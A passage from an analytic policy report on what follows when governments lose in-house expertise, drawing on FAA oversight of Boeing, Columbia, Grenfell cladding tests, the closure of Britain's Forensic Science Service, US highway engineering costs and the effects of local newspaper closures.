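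The FAA still didn't catch every production fault after it took back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates from Boeing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. FAA staff must have issued that aircraft's certificate, because Boeing had no authority to do so then. Boeing workers had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without four bolts. Nobody had recorded the opening, so later inspectors didn't know to check the panel. When the primary record is missing, an independent inspector can do little unless someone looks at the part itself.

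From September 2025 the FAA and Boeing issued certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA said eight months of data showed comparable production quality whether it or Boeing issued the certificates. On 20 July 2026 it returned the task to Boeing for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. It said its inspectors would keep auditing the factories and could now look for problems earlier in production.

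Having FAA and Boeing staff take turns certifying aircraft was a good idea, and few regulators have tried anything like it. It let the FAA compare the two groups on similar aircraft without waiting for an accident. But it could only reveal differences in fairly common errors. Suppose each group certified 200 aircraft, FAA staff let a serious defect through once in 1,000 aircraft, and Boeing's staff did so twice as often. There would still be a 55% chance that neither group let any through, and their records would look equally good. Boeing's staff also knew that the FAA was comparing them, so they may have been more careful than they will be in five years. And the trial didn't show how they would handle a flaw in a new design.

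The decision makes the FAA's remaining oversight more important, but the FAA is short of staff for that too. In February 2026 the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had too few resources to oversee United Airlines. The shortage is a reason to free inspectors from signing certificates at Boeing, but it also raises doubt that they will spend the time saved on Boeing's factories, since they are needed to oversee United as well.

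### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch. NASA had handed much of the shuttle's daily operation to contractors from 1996 and cut its own workforce, although it kept many skilled engineers.

Boeing, one of the contractors, assessed the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. Its analysts used a computer model that engineers had tested only on far smaller pieces of debris, and the person who ran it had used it only twice before. NASA's own engineers wanted photographs of the wing, which would have been independent evidence, but managers didn't pursue their requests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) also criticised NASA's habit of using PowerPoint slides instead of technical papers, six years before Haddon-Cave made a similar complaint.

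NASA responded by creating the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which has its own budget and runs its own tests and analyses for projects across the agency. An engineer with a doubt can now take it to people who don't answer to the project's manager. The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew, but this is weak evidence that the centre made it safer, because at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, 22 flights would pass without a loss about two times in three.

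### Could regulators do without delegation?

The best argument for delegation is that regulators can't match the industry's staff or pay. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told a Senate committee that taking all of the delegated certification work in-house would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Roughly one billion passengers flew on US routes each year at the time, so the cost would have been less than $2 per passenger, and money isn't the main obstacle. It would be harder to find 10,000 engineers who would rather review aircraft than design them, and to keep their knowledge current when they no longer do design work.

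The safety record also supports delegation. US passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person, flying mostly aircraft whose manufacturers had done much of the certification work. That record would be very hard to explain if delegation were as dangerous as the Nimrod and 737 MAX inquiries might suggest.

The authorities in these cases didn't need a workforce as large as the manufacturer's. The MOD needed a few people to read BAE's reports and take them to Kinloss. The FAA needed engineers who understood one piece of software well, and NASA needed photographs of one wing. These needs are easier to see afterwards, since a small team can't know in advance which of thousands of components will fail. It can still check the most dangerous and novel items itself, along with a random sample of the rest, and insist on seeing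 test results and hardware instead of summaries. That requires fewer people than full certification, but they have to be good enough to argue with the manufacturer's experts.

The inquiries can't be used to work out how many checkers are enough, because each followed a failure. Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally, yet most of the aircraft those cases covered did not crash. So a bad check seldom leads quickly to a disaster, which makes it tempting to keep cutting checkers and hard to prove that any particular cut was a mistake.

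## Public inquiries: government laboratories that were sold or closed

A small team of officials can argue with a manufacturer's experts more easily if it can run its own tests. The British government gave up two testing laboratories. In 1997 it sold the Building Research Establishment (BRE), which studied how buildings burn, and in 2012 it closed the Forensic Science Service (FSS), which examined evidence from crimes in England and Wales.

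### Why the government gave them up

In the mid-1990s ministers reviewed the state's laboratories and sold several whose services they thought customers could buy on the market. They sold BRE to a non-profit foundation, so it had no shareholders to satisfy, but it had to earn its income from contracts, including some with companies whose products it tested.

The FSS was losing money, about £2 million a month according to the ministers who announced its closure in December 2010. They argued that private laboratories could take over. Lord Hanson, an earlier police minister, says in Parallel Parliament's *National Police Service Debate* (2026), a record of House of Lords proceedings, that he rejected privatisation in 2009–10.

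Covering the FSS's losses of £2 million a month would have cost £24 million a year. Even allowing for inflation, that is a small fraction of the roughly £550 million a year that ministers and officials say police forces now spend on forensics (House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee concluded in 2011 that the losses arose mainly because police forces had moved work into their own laboratories and bought the rest under contracts that drove down prices. Some of the money the FSS was losing was therefore still public spending, in police budgets.

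Ministers had a reasonable case for closing the Forensic Science Service (FSS). Its losses would probably have grown as police forces took more work away, and subsidising it could have put private laboratories out of business. Those laboratories were a useful check on the FSS. One of them re-examined clothing from suspects in the 1993 murder of Stephen Lawrence and found blood and fibres that the FSS had missed, which helped to convict two men in 2012. Ministers should probably have subsidised a smaller FSS for work that companies couldn't do profitably and left the rest to competition.

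### How the government stopped asking

On 14 June 2017 a fire in a flat spread over the outside of Grenfell Tower, a London housing block, and killed 72 people. A refurbishment had covered the concrete building with panels made of two thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

After selling BRE, the government department in charge of building rules failed to remain an informed buyer of its advice. According to the final report of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024), the department narrowed the fire-safety advice it requested from BRE and sometimes stopped investigations before they reached a conclusion. It left the fire-safety guidance to one relatively junior official, who didn't tell senior colleagues about serious risks he knew of.

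That guidance let builders choose cladding by a rating called Class 0, which came from small-scale tests and mostly described a product's surface. Such tests can't show how a whole wall will burn. In 1999 a parliamentary committee recommended using a new large-scale test instead, and warned the department not to wait for a fatal fire. In 2001 BRE ran a large-scale test on aluminium panels with a polyethylene core, and they burned violently. The department didn't publish the result, warn builders or find out how many buildings had such panels. BRE didn't explain the danger clearly to the department. Class 0 stayed in the guidance until after the Grenfell fire.

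The 2001 test had produced the right result 16 years before the fire, so a shortage of testing wasn't the main problem. BRE's faults also began before its sale. In 1991, when the government still owned it, BRE investigated a fire that had climbed an 11-storey block at Knowsley Heights, near Liverpool. Its report didn't mention that the cladding panels could burn, and the inquiry suspects that one of the report's authors hadn't realised they could. BRE recognised from then on that small-scale tests were inadequate, but didn't tell the government.

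Public ownership had therefore not made BRE rigorous or candid. The sale made matters worse by giving BRE a reason to please the companies whose products it tested, while the government was asking it fewer questions.

### Tests that the customer controlled

In the large-scale test, known as BS 8414, technicians light a fire at the foot of a full-size section of wall and measure the temperature higher up. A pass covers only the exact combination of materials tested. Inside Housing's *How the products used in Grenfell Tower's cladding system were tested* explains that the insulation maker Celotex had noticed a rival, Kingspan, using one such pass to sell its insulation for many different walls. Celotex wanted its own pass, but its first attempt, at BRE in February 2014, failed.

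For the second attempt, in May 2014, the wall contained fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards, placed near the temperature sensors used to judge whether it passed. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 25* reports that cladding panels hid the boards, and that these panels were 8 mm thick instead of 12 mm and a different colour from the rest. The BRE employee questioned about the test said he had thought all the panels were 12 mm thick and had attributed the different colour to supply shortages. But he had signed a delivery note that gave the thickness as 8 mm. Nobody could find a delivery note for the magnesium oxide boards.

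BRE's report on the test didn't mention the boards, and Celotex advertised the insulation as suitable for tall buildings. When the alteration came to light in 2018, Inside Housing reported that BRE defended its failure to notice the boards. The inquiry found BRE complicit. It also found that senior BRE staff had advised Celotex and Kingspan on how to meet the test's criteria. This meant BRE was no longer an independent check on those companies.

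The altered test doesn't explain the whole disaster, because the inquiry's first report, in 2019, identified the panels, not the insulation, as the main reason the fire spread. The panels' maker, Arconic, had known since 2005 that they reacted very dangerously to fire when folded into hanging "cassettes", the form used at Grenfell. In December 2014 a French laboratory rated the cassettes Class E, far below the Class B that Arconic had been advertising. The test was sound, but Arconic owned the result and didn't pass it on to the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial body that certifies building products.

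The BBA repeatedly asked Arconic for information, received nothing new and renewed the certificate anyway. In Kingspan's certificate, it used wording that Kingspan had suggested, taken from the company's marketing. A builder who compared Kingspan's brochure with the certificate would have found that they agreed, but only because Kingspan was the source of both.

A company can test in several laboratories and publish only the results it likes, so having more laboratories wouldn't have solved this problem. Requiring every laboratory to publish every result, including failures, would do more. It would also help if someone with no link to the customer took the test wall apart afterwards and photographed what was inside.

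### What the Grenfell inquiry has led to

The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator whose work would include testing and certifying products and keeping a public library of test data. It also recommended a chief construction adviser, so that ministers would have an expert of their own. The government accepted a single regulator but declined to let it test and certify products, because the regulator would then be regulating its own work. The objection is reasonable, but the decision leaves testing with laboratories that depend on manufacturers for income. The regulator could avoid the conflict by testing a random sample of products bought on the open market, without certifying any.

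On 6 October 2026 the government appointed Sergio Cavalaro, an engineering professor at Loughborough University, as its first permanent Chief Construction and Scientific Adviser, for a three-year term. Designing Buildings' *Chief Construction and Scientific Adviser* (2026) reports that he takes over from an interim adviser, Thouria Istephan, who sat on the inquiry's panel. One adviser can tell ministers what questions to ask but can't replace a department of fire engineers.

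The single regulator needs new legislation and will take longer. As a first step, in January 2026 the government moved the Building Safety Regulator, which approves work on high-rise housing in England, out of the Health and Safety Executive and into a separate body. Its delays had held up housebuilding, but by June it was deciding applications faster than new ones arrived, and in 12 weeks had ruled on schemes covering nearly 15,000 homes, according to Construction Enquirer's *BSR turns the tide as approvals outpace new home applications* (2026). These figures measure the regulator's speed, not how many unsafe designs it catches.

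The government also keeps a public tracker, the Cabinet Office's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 recommendations* (2025), last updated in October 2026. A similar list in 1999 would have let anyone see that the department hadn't acted on the committee's advice about Class 0. The Metropolitan Police has asked prosecutors to consider charges against 54 people and 20 companies, according to Scottish Construction Now's *Police submit Grenfell investigation file to Crown Prosecution Service*, and prosecutors are still considering the case.

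### What replaced the Forensic Science Service

Police forces were supposed to buy forensic work from competing companies, but spending on forensic services fell from £120 million in 2008 to about £50 million in 2018, according to a speaker in Parallel Parliament's *Forensic Science and the Criminal Justice System (S&T Committee Report) Debate* (2021). Several companies went into administration or had their work suspended. In January 2026 officials put spending on private laboratories at £78 million to £90 million a year, though this may not cover the same services as the earlier figures. One company, Eurofins, now does more than 80% of the private laboratories' work.

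Eurofins is so dominant a supplier that it is hard to discipline. If the Forensic Science Regulator stopped it from working, police forces would have almost nowhere else to send samples. The regulator gained legal powers after the closure, but it has only 14 staff and spends almost all its budget on their pay, according to *Rebuilding Forensic Science for Criminal Justice* (Miller, 2026).

The Home Office gave up its forensic laboratory, and about 85% of police spending on forensics now stays inside the 43 forces, which each set their own priorities and train their own staff. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, told the Lords committee that for some time the Home Office had "one man and his dog" working on forensics. Ministers don't know exactly how much each force spends, how long its delays are or how it divides work between its own laboratory and private ones.

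The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee published its conclusions in *Rebuilding forensic science for criminal justice* on 17 February 2026. The committee's summary, reprinted in Wired-Gov's *Collapsing forensic science system is a national scandal in the making*, describes a market close to monopoly, poorly overseen police laboratories and more than 20,000 digital devices awaiting examination.

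That backlog is weak evidence against the closure. Phones and laptops have multiplied since 2012, and a state laboratory might have struggled with them too. Jones also pointed out that police may seize ten devices, examine the one they need within 24 hours and leave the other nine in the queue. A better measure would be the number of investigations waiting for a device they need.

The loss of rare skills has more to do with how the new system works. Companies can't make money from fibre and footprint analysis, because police seldom order it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that England and Wales need 60 fibre examinations a year. A single national laboratory could keep a few specialists in regular practice, but 43 separate laboratories would average fewer than two cases each. Yet this work can decide the most serious cases. The forensic scientist Angela Gallop told the committee that investigators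 could not have solved the Lawrence murder, or a set of killings on the Welsh coast, without textile fibres.

Research suffers for a similar reason. A force or company that develops a new method pays the whole cost, while everyone who uses the method benefits. The committee asked the government to set up a National Institute for Forensic Science in 2026 to coordinate research, preserve rare skills and train scientists.

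### The evidence in storage

The government kept the FSS's archive in a state-owned company, Forensic Archive Ltd, which holds more than 4.5 million exhibits, including case files and DNA samples. But the archive mainly covers the FSS's own work. Evidence gathered since 2012 is spread among police forces and private companies, which have lost some items and stored others badly. The Lords committee says this has caused prosecutions to collapse and could prevent retesting and appeals.

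Andrew Malkinson's case shows why old samples matter. He spent 17 years in prison for a rape he didn't commit. Greater Manchester Police had disposed of the victim's clothing, so improvements in DNA testing could help him only because samples from the clothing survived in the forensic archive. New tests on them pointed to another man, and the Court of Appeal quashed Malkinson's conviction in 2023.

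A stored sample is a primary record that scientists can later test with methods that didn't exist when police collected it. A second laboratory can also use it to repeat the first one's work, as happened in the Lawrence case. A written report of the original test, even an accurate one, allows neither. The committee wants an independent national store to take over long-term storage from the police. Amanda-Jane Balfour, the Home Office's director of forensic services, told the committee that Forensic Archive Ltd could take on more material.

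### Whether the defence can check

In a criminal trial, the defence has the strongest motive to find a mistake in the prosecution's forensic evidence, but it needs an expert to do so, and legal aid usually pays. The committee heard that defence experts may earn half what prosecution experts get for the same work. The Justice Gap's *Peers warn miscarriages of justice inevitable after ‘shocking abdication of responsibility’* (2026) reports the committee's view that defence experts are too few and poorly funded, and vary in quality. Prosecutors also often begin with a short summary of the forensic findings, which may lack the detail the defence needs to know what to challenge.

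Sarah Sackman, a justice minister, replied that she had seen no evidence that defendants were failing to get experts at current rates. That isn't very reassuring, because a solicitor who gives up looking for an expert may leave no record of the search, and defendants who do get an expert may not get a good one.

Miller cites an analysis of 218 unsafe rulings that the Court of Appeal considered between 2010 and 2016, in which forensic evidence made up about a third of the misleading evidence. This shows that misleading forensic evidence can do serious harm, but not that closing the FSS led to more wrongful convictions, because many of the original trials must have taken place while it was open. Nobody has published error rates for forensic work before and after the closure. Much of the committee's evidence came from scientists and lawyers who want more money for their field, but they are also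 the people best placed to see the damage, and ministers accept much of their assessment.

AI could help with the digital backlog, and the committee proposes research on trusted AI tools for searching devices. It also warns that current methods can't identify deepfaked evidence. To test tools for searching devices or detecting deepfakes, laboratories will need devices and recordings whose contents they know for certain, and defence experts will need access to the original device as well as the tool's report.

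### Would a police-run service be independent?

In a January 2026 white paper on police reform, the government proposed a National Police Service that would run a national forensics service, buy equipment centrally and plan the workforce. This would undo much of the fragmentation but leave forensic science under police control.

The Lords committee wants a "sterile corridor" between scientists and investigators, as in Scotland, where forensic staff work for the authority that oversees the police, not for the police force. Gallop, who co-chaired an earlier inquiry into forensics, objected more strongly in a letter to Jones, calling the plan "a major misstep" that would lead to many more miscarriages of justice, according to The Justice Gap's *Why is the government ignoring evidence-based reports warning against police control* (2026). She would rather revive the private market, with the Home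 Office setting prices and dividing up the work. She has founded forensic companies, so she knows that market well but isn't a neutral judge of it.

Jones told the committee that training, accreditation and the regulator's code can protect independence inside the police, and that Finland's forensic service is also part of its police. She didn't rule out moving to the Scottish model later. The UK Government published its *Government response to Rebuilding Forensic Science for Criminal Justice* (2026) on 21 April. Miller says the response supports a national service but is unenthusiastic about the sterile corridor, and that it largely ignores the committee's short-term proposals.

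Jones also argued that "the evidence tells you what it tells you". This is least convincing for evidence people have to interpret. In a small experiment in 2006, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave five fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that each examiner had matched years earlier, and told them the prints came from a notorious false match. Four of the five no longer called them a match. Someone also has to decide which items to test, and detectives who are sure they have the right man have little reason to pay for a test that might clear him.

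Moving scientists to a separate employer wouldn't stop a detective from telling a private laboratory whom he suspects or ordering only the tests he wants. Keeping irrelevant details from examiners would do more about the first problem, and letting scientists choose some tests would help with the second. Both safeguards are easier to protect if the scientists' budget and promotions don't depend on the police.

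A national police-run service would probably still be more independent than the present arrangement, in which many scientists work for the same force as the detectives. But the government is designing a new organisation anyway, so separating it from the police now would cost much less than in ten years. If ministers keep it inside the police, they should at least spend more on defence experts, who would then be almost the only outsiders checking its work.

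### How long the damage took to show

| | BRE | FSS |
|---|---|---|
| Government gave it up | 1997 | 2012 |
| Parliament warned of the risk | 1999, about cladding tests | 2011, before the closure |
| Failure became plain | 2017 fire | 2019 Lords report |
| Reform by December 2026 | Permanent adviser in post, single regulator still to come | National service planned |
| Expected completion | Depends on legislation | 2034 |

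The effects of closing the FSS showed within seven years. By 2019 the Lords committee was warning that crimes might go unsolved and miscarriages of justice increase, according to UK Parliament's *UK Forensic science is in a state of crisis*. The Grenfell fire exposed the failures in cladding tests 20 years after BRE was sold. The forensic problems showed sooner partly because forensic companies went bankrupt in public, while a wall with a misleading certificate looks the same as a safe one until it burns. But bankruptcies only reveal a loss of capacity, and wrongful convictions caused by today's forensic mistakes could take as long to surface as Malkinson's did.

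Rebuilding has been slow in both cases. Britain had a new military aviation regulator less than four years after the Nimrod crash, but the permanent construction adviser took office more than nine years after Grenfell. Some of that delay came from the inquiry, which took seven years. Waiting for a full explanation before making any repairs can delay them by a decade. The forensic reforms, if they finish on time, will take full effect 22 years after the FSS closed.

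Money can replace buildings and equipment fairly quickly. Skilled staff take longer, because a new fibre examiner needs an experienced one to learn from and enough cases to practise on, and both are disappearing. Research teams need years of steady funding before they produce methods that courts will accept. Trust may take longer still to recover. BRE never closed, and after Grenfell it still had its laboratory and many of its experts. But the owners of tall buildings could no longer rely on the certificates, so they had to find out what was in their walls.

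No later government can replace physical evidence once it is lost. Keeping the Forensic Science Service's archive was probably the best decision ministers made during the closure, but the archive does not cover evidence that police have since thrown away, or never collected because nobody left in the laboratory would have known how to use it.

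## Statistical studies: states that lost engineers and towns that lost newspapers

Most institutions that lose their experts carry on, perhaps a little worse than before, without a disaster on the scale of Grenfell to prompt an inquiry. Economists can sometimes detect this slower damage by comparing many places. In the United States, they have done so for state highway departments that lost engineers and counties that lost newspapers.

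### What a state engineer is worth

American states mostly hire private contractors to build their roads. State engineers, or consultants working for the state, decide what a road needs, draw up the plans and estimate the price. Contractors then bid for the work, and the state inspects the result. To be an informed buyer, a state needs people who can plan, price and inspect roads well, but employment in state highway departments fell by about 40,000, or 20%, between 1997 and 2020.

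For *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs* (2024), Liscow, Nober and Slattery surveyed 123 highway officials and 211 contractors about a hypothetical project to resurface five miles of flat two-lane road. Understaffing worried 88% of the officials and 59% of the contractors, and 64% of the officials and 78% of the contractors said that relying on consultants raised costs. Only about 13.5% of the officials and 3% of the contractors who received the survey answered it, so people with a grievance may be overrepresented. Officials also have an interest in saying they need more colleagues. The contractors' agreement is more persuasive because a contractor can profit from a customer who doesn't know what things should cost.

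One contractor complained about outside inspectors who ask the contractor for the quantities and write them down. An inspection report made that way will always agree with the contractor's invoice.

No national record of each project's cost existed, so Liscow and colleagues requested figures from all 50 states and randomly chose five similar resurfacing projects from each. They adjusted for differences such as weather, local wages and population density. One more highway employee per 1,000 residents was associated with 26% lower costs per mile, or about 23% after converting from the logarithmic units of the analysis. Liscow (2026) repeated the 26% figure in a presentation to Oregon legislators, *Why Is US Transportation Infrastructure So Expensive to Build?*

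This evidence is weak. The average state has only 0.92 highway employees per 1,000 residents, so adding one more per 1,000 would more than double its workforce. The 95% confidence interval runs from 44% lower costs to 6% higher, so staffing might have no effect. States with more highway staff may also differ from the others in ways the adjustments missed.

The survey answers have a similar problem. Liscow and colleagues compared 79 of them with costs and found no clear relationship for most. One exception was concern about consultants. Costs were about 19% higher for each additional standard deviation of concern. The cost figures exclude the consultants' fees, so high hourly rates can't explain the difference. But officials in an expensive state may blame consultants for costs that have another cause.

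### Evidence from retirements

California's records come closer to showing cause and effect. In *State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs*, Liscow, Slattery and Nober (2025) studied the state's highway department, which has 7,000 engineers in 12 districts. Many retire soon after they reach the pension threshold at age 50, so the timing should depend more on their age than on the condition of the roads. For each district and year, they compared the share of engineers who retired with the cost of projects awarded that year, controlling for lasting differences between districts and for statewide changes.

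When an extra 1% of a district's engineers retired, the average project cost 4.3% more (confidence interval about 0.8% to 7.8%) and took 12 days longer. The median project's cost rose 2.3%, which wasn't statistically significant, so a few expensive projects may account for much of the average increase. Engineers might also choose to retire when they see a difficult project coming. Liscow and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for the mix of projects, which makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out.

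They estimate that losing 1% of the state's engineers, or 60 people, would save $14.4 million in pay and add $80.2 million to project costs. The often-quoted claim that experienced engineers repay their cost six times over comes from this estimate. If costs rose by 2.3% instead, the ratio would be three to one, and at the bottom of the confidence interval the state would roughly break even. It is reasonable to bet that experienced engineers pay for themselves, but the six-to-one ratio is too uncertain to use in a budget.

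The retirement analysis can't separate the effect of losing experience from the effect of having fewer staff. A second analysis in the same study examines experience more directly, using an engineer's pay relative to others in the same job and year as a rough measure of quality. Having a project head at the 75th percentile of quality rather than the 25th was associated with 14% lower costs, or $384,000 on the median project. The quality of the engineer who supervises construction made almost no difference to total costs, although better supervisors did reduce overruns. The plans and the winning bid settle most of the price before construction starts. Expertise therefore seems to be worth most when the state is deciding what to ask for, which is also when a state that relies on consultants is least likely to have its own expert involved.

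Pew Charitable Trusts (2026), a research and policy organisation, misreported this result. Pew wrote that projects managed by skilled state engineers cost about 14% less than those run by consultants. The 14% compares stronger state engineers with weaker ones, and the study contains no such estimate for consultants. Anyone who opens the original study can easily find the mistake, but an AI system that relied on Pew's more readable article would repeat it.

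### The Pentagon tries to hire expertise back

The Pentagon's attempt to replace contractors with its own employees was less encouraging than the savings from in-house experts would suggest. Contractors' share of its workforce costs rose from 26% in 2000 to 39% in 2009, according to the Department of Defense's *SECDEF STATEMENT* (2010), the prepared text of a speech by Defense Secretary Robert Gates. In 2009 Gates announced a plan to cut about 33,000 contractors by 2015 and hire 39,000 government employees, 20,000 of whom would work on acquisition, the buying of equipment and services.

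In August 2010 Gates ended the automatic replacement of contractors with government staff. The Pentagon had hired about 5,000 people by then. Government Executive's *Pentagon abandons insourcing effort* (2010) quotes him as saying, "We weren't seeing the savings we had hoped from insourcing". The Lexington Institute's *CSIS Study Pounds Final Nail Into Insourcing's Coffin*, a hostile commentary, reports that government employees were first forecast to cost 40% less than contractors, and later 25% less.

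Federal News Network's *Will Hegseth's insourcing push really cut waste?* goes further than Gates did and describes the conversions as more expensive than expected, though nobody can say by how much. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, reported in *Defense Workforce* (2012) that the Pentagon didn't know how many contractor employees it had replaced. One Navy command had put 348 of its 354 new posts in the wrong category. The Pentagon had also set no measure of whether the programme was rebuilding expertise as intended, so it lacked the records needed to tell whether it had succeeded.

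The Pentagon's disappointment is consistent with the California results because the two concern different savings. The Pentagon hoped to pay less for the same labour, but a later Pentagon comparison, reviewed in GAO's *CIVILIAN AND CONTRACTOR WORKFORCES* (2018), found that neither civilians nor contractors were generally cheaper. California saved money because its engineers lowered the price of roads, so a good engineer there could be worth employing even at a higher salary than a consultant's. Stan Soloway, who led a contractors' trade group in 2010, told Federal News Network that either side could have done most of the work the Pentagon brought in-house. He isn't a neutral witness, but if he is right, the Pentagon mostly hired people whose expertise it didn't need to judge its suppliers.

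Gates did allow exceptions for acquisition staff. Their number grew by 27,000, or 21%, from 2008, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon Grew Acquisition Workforce, But Not Necessarily in Right Places* (2015). But it takes longer to find out whether new employees can challenge a supplier than to count them, and GAO couldn't tell how far skill gaps remained, partly because ten career fields hadn't tested their staff again.

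### How many newspapers have gone

A highway department can decide to hire engineers, but nobody is responsible for making sure a town has a reporter. The standard count of American local news comes from *The State of Local News 2025* (2025), a report by Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. According to Fortune's (2025) account of the report, the number of newspapers in the country fell 39%, from 7,325 in 2005 to 4,490 in 2025, with 136 closing in the past year.

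Medill found 213 counties with no locally based source of news ("news deserts"), up from 150 in 2005, according to PRSA's *As Newspapers Close, News Deserts Expand, Report Finds* (2025). Another 1,524 counties, about half of those in the country, have one source left.

Half of the newspapers that closed in the latest count belonged to independent owners with five papers or fewer, according to Axios' *Independent newspapers disappear as private investment firms take over* (2025). Only eight belonged to investment firms that buy newspapers and cut their staff, though these firms often get the blame. Poynter, a journalism institute, lists rising newsprint costs, falling advertising and the lack of anyone to take over when an owner dies as reasons for closures.

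Counting newspapers by county misses some of the loss in local coverage. Bell, a small city in Los Angeles County, paid its chief administrator a salary of nearly $800,000 until two *Los Angeles Times* reporters exposed it in 2010. No newspaper had been covering Bell's government regularly. Los Angeles County has many news outlets, so a county map of news deserts wouldn't have marked Bell. Such counts also give a paper with one reporter the same weight as a paper with thirty.

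### Closures as natural experiments

Newspapers close in different places in different years, which gives researchers something like an experiment, though they can't choose at random which papers close. The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares how an outcome changed in a place that lost its paper with how it changed over the same period in a place that didn't.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a county borrows at 4.00% before its paper closes and 3.90% afterwards. Looking at that county alone, one might conclude that the closure did no harm. But if a similar county that kept its paper went from 4.00% to 3.83%, interest rates were falling everywhere, and the first county missed out on part of the fall. The estimated effect of the closure is

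(3.90 − 4.00) − (3.83 − 4.00) = 0.07 percentage points

This is 7 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The method depends on the assumption that the two counties would have changed by the same amount if the paper had stayed open. Nobody can observe that directly, and most of the argument about these studies is over whether it is true.

### What lenders charge

American towns and counties borrow by selling bonds. In the council example, a reporter at budget meetings might notice a wrong figure, and investors may lend at lower interest rates to a government whose officials know a reporter is watching. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020) tested this in *Financing dies in darkness* by tracking interest rates on local government bonds before and after newspaper closures.

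In the three years after a newspaper closed, the interest rate on new local bonds rose by 5.5 basis points relative to places without a closure. The rate rose by 10.6 basis points for revenue bonds, which a local government repays from the income of a particular project, such as a toll bridge. Money for a single project is easier to misuse, so lenders have more reason to care whether anyone monitors it.

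On a $100 million bond, an extra 10 basis points (0.1%) of interest costs a town $100,000 a year, or $1 million over ten years if it repays the whole sum at the end. Gao and colleagues' widely quoted figure of $650,000 per bond issue comes from the same calculation for their average issue of $65 million. Using their main estimate of 5.5 basis points instead of 10 would give about $360,000.

For a large borrower, the extra $100,000 a year in interest might pay for a reporter. A small town that borrows $5 million would pay only $2,750 a year more at 5.5 basis points, which wouldn't keep a newspaper open for long. Rebuild Local News, a group that campaigns for support for local journalism, estimates the national total in *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs* by applying an average premium of 8.6 basis points to places without local news. That total is reliable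 only if what happened soon after particular closures holds for news deserts in general.

The changes in the governments themselves may matter more than the interest. After a closure, county governments employed about four more people per 1,000 residents, collected $85 more in tax per resident and ran deficits $53 larger per resident. In a county of 50,000 people, the added deficit comes to about $2.7 million. Gao and colleagues interpret these changes as inefficiency, but the extra staff might provide better services that residents want. The changes in borrowing are harder to explain innocently. Governments more often refinanced bonds early in ways that nearly always lose money, and more often sold bonds through private negotiation instead of competitive bidding.

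Lenders might also charge more because they know less. After a newspaper closed, prices for the same bond varied about 5% more between trades, a sign that investors were less sure what it was worth. Even an honest government would then pay more to borrow, because it would have lost the independent reporting that made its honesty believable.

### Companies that break the rules

Newspapers watch employers as well as councils, but they sometimes hold back because many depend on local companies for advertising. Gao and colleagues cite a case in which the local press played down pollution with a toxic chemical, C8, by DuPont, the area's dominant employer. A paper that won't offend its main advertiser has much the same weakness as a laboratory that depends on the manufacturers whose products it tests.

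Despite this conflict, companies appear to behave worse when local newspapers close. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) used records of penalties from 44 agencies for offences such as pollution, unsafe workplaces and fraud. The records covered 26,450 violations at 10,647 sites belonging to 1,383 listed companies. The study compared sites in places where a newspaper closed with sites in places with no closure, including other sites of the same companies.

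Over the three years after a newspaper closed, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. The rise in violations is very small, equal to 11 more at a group of sites that would otherwise have had 1,000. The rise in penalties is much larger but probably less stable, because a few huge fines can dominate the total.

Both figures cover only violations that an agency detected. If newspapers also help agencies find violations, much of a closure's effect could go unrecorded. For example, agencies might catch half of 100 violations while a newspaper is open. After it closes, companies might commit 110 violations and agencies might catch 46%. Recorded violations would then rise from 50 to about 51, although actual violations rose by 10%. Heese and colleagues therefore regard their estimates as a likely lower bound.

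### Voters

Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2011) tracked the opening and closing of American daily newspapers from 1869 to 2004. They compared changes in voter turnout in the affected counties with changes in other counties of the same state at the same time. One more newspaper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points. Most of the effect came from a county's first paper, which raised turnout by about 1 point, or 500 votes in a county with 50,000 eligible voters.

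After radio and television arrived, newspapers had less effect on turnout in presidential elections but about as much as before in congressional elections. That makes sense if broadcasters could replace what papers told people about a president but had little airtime for each of several hundred members of Congress. A chatbot may also be better on national politics than on a single county, since it has far more material about national politics to draw on.

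Turnout is only indirect evidence of what voters know. Snyder and Strömberg (2010) studied voters' knowledge directly by comparing congressional districts. Some districts happen to match the area where a newspaper sells, while others cut across several papers' territories, so no paper has much reason to write about any one representative. In badly matched districts, papers covered the representative less and voters were less likely to recall the representative's name. Representatives with less coverage testified less often at congressional hearings, and their districts received less federal money. The comparison doesn't involve newspaper closures, so the decline of towns that lose papers can't explain the results, though well-matched and badly matched districts may differ in other ways.

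### Do papers close because the town is declining?

The main objection to the studies of borrowing and violations is that local economic decline could explain their results. A struggling town is likely to lose its shops, its advertisers and then its newspaper. The same decline would make its government a riskier borrower and might tempt companies to break rules. Borrowing costs could therefore rise after a closure even if officials had never feared the paper. Gao and colleagues made three further comparisons to test this objection.

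| Comparison | Rise in borrowing costs | What decline alone would predict |
|---|---|---|
| County that lost a paper against a neighbour of similar population that kept one | 7.3 basis points more in the county that lost its paper | Similar changes in both |
| Closures in counties with few papers against closures in counties with many | 10.3 basis points with few papers, no significant rise with many | Similar rises in both |
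| Closures made more likely by the arrival of Craigslist | 4 to 6 basis points | No rise caused by these closures |

Neighbouring counties share a regional economy, but one can decline faster than the other, and that decline may be why its paper closes. The second comparison has a different weakness, because counties with few papers tend to be smaller, and a shock that a big county could absorb might damage a small county's credit.

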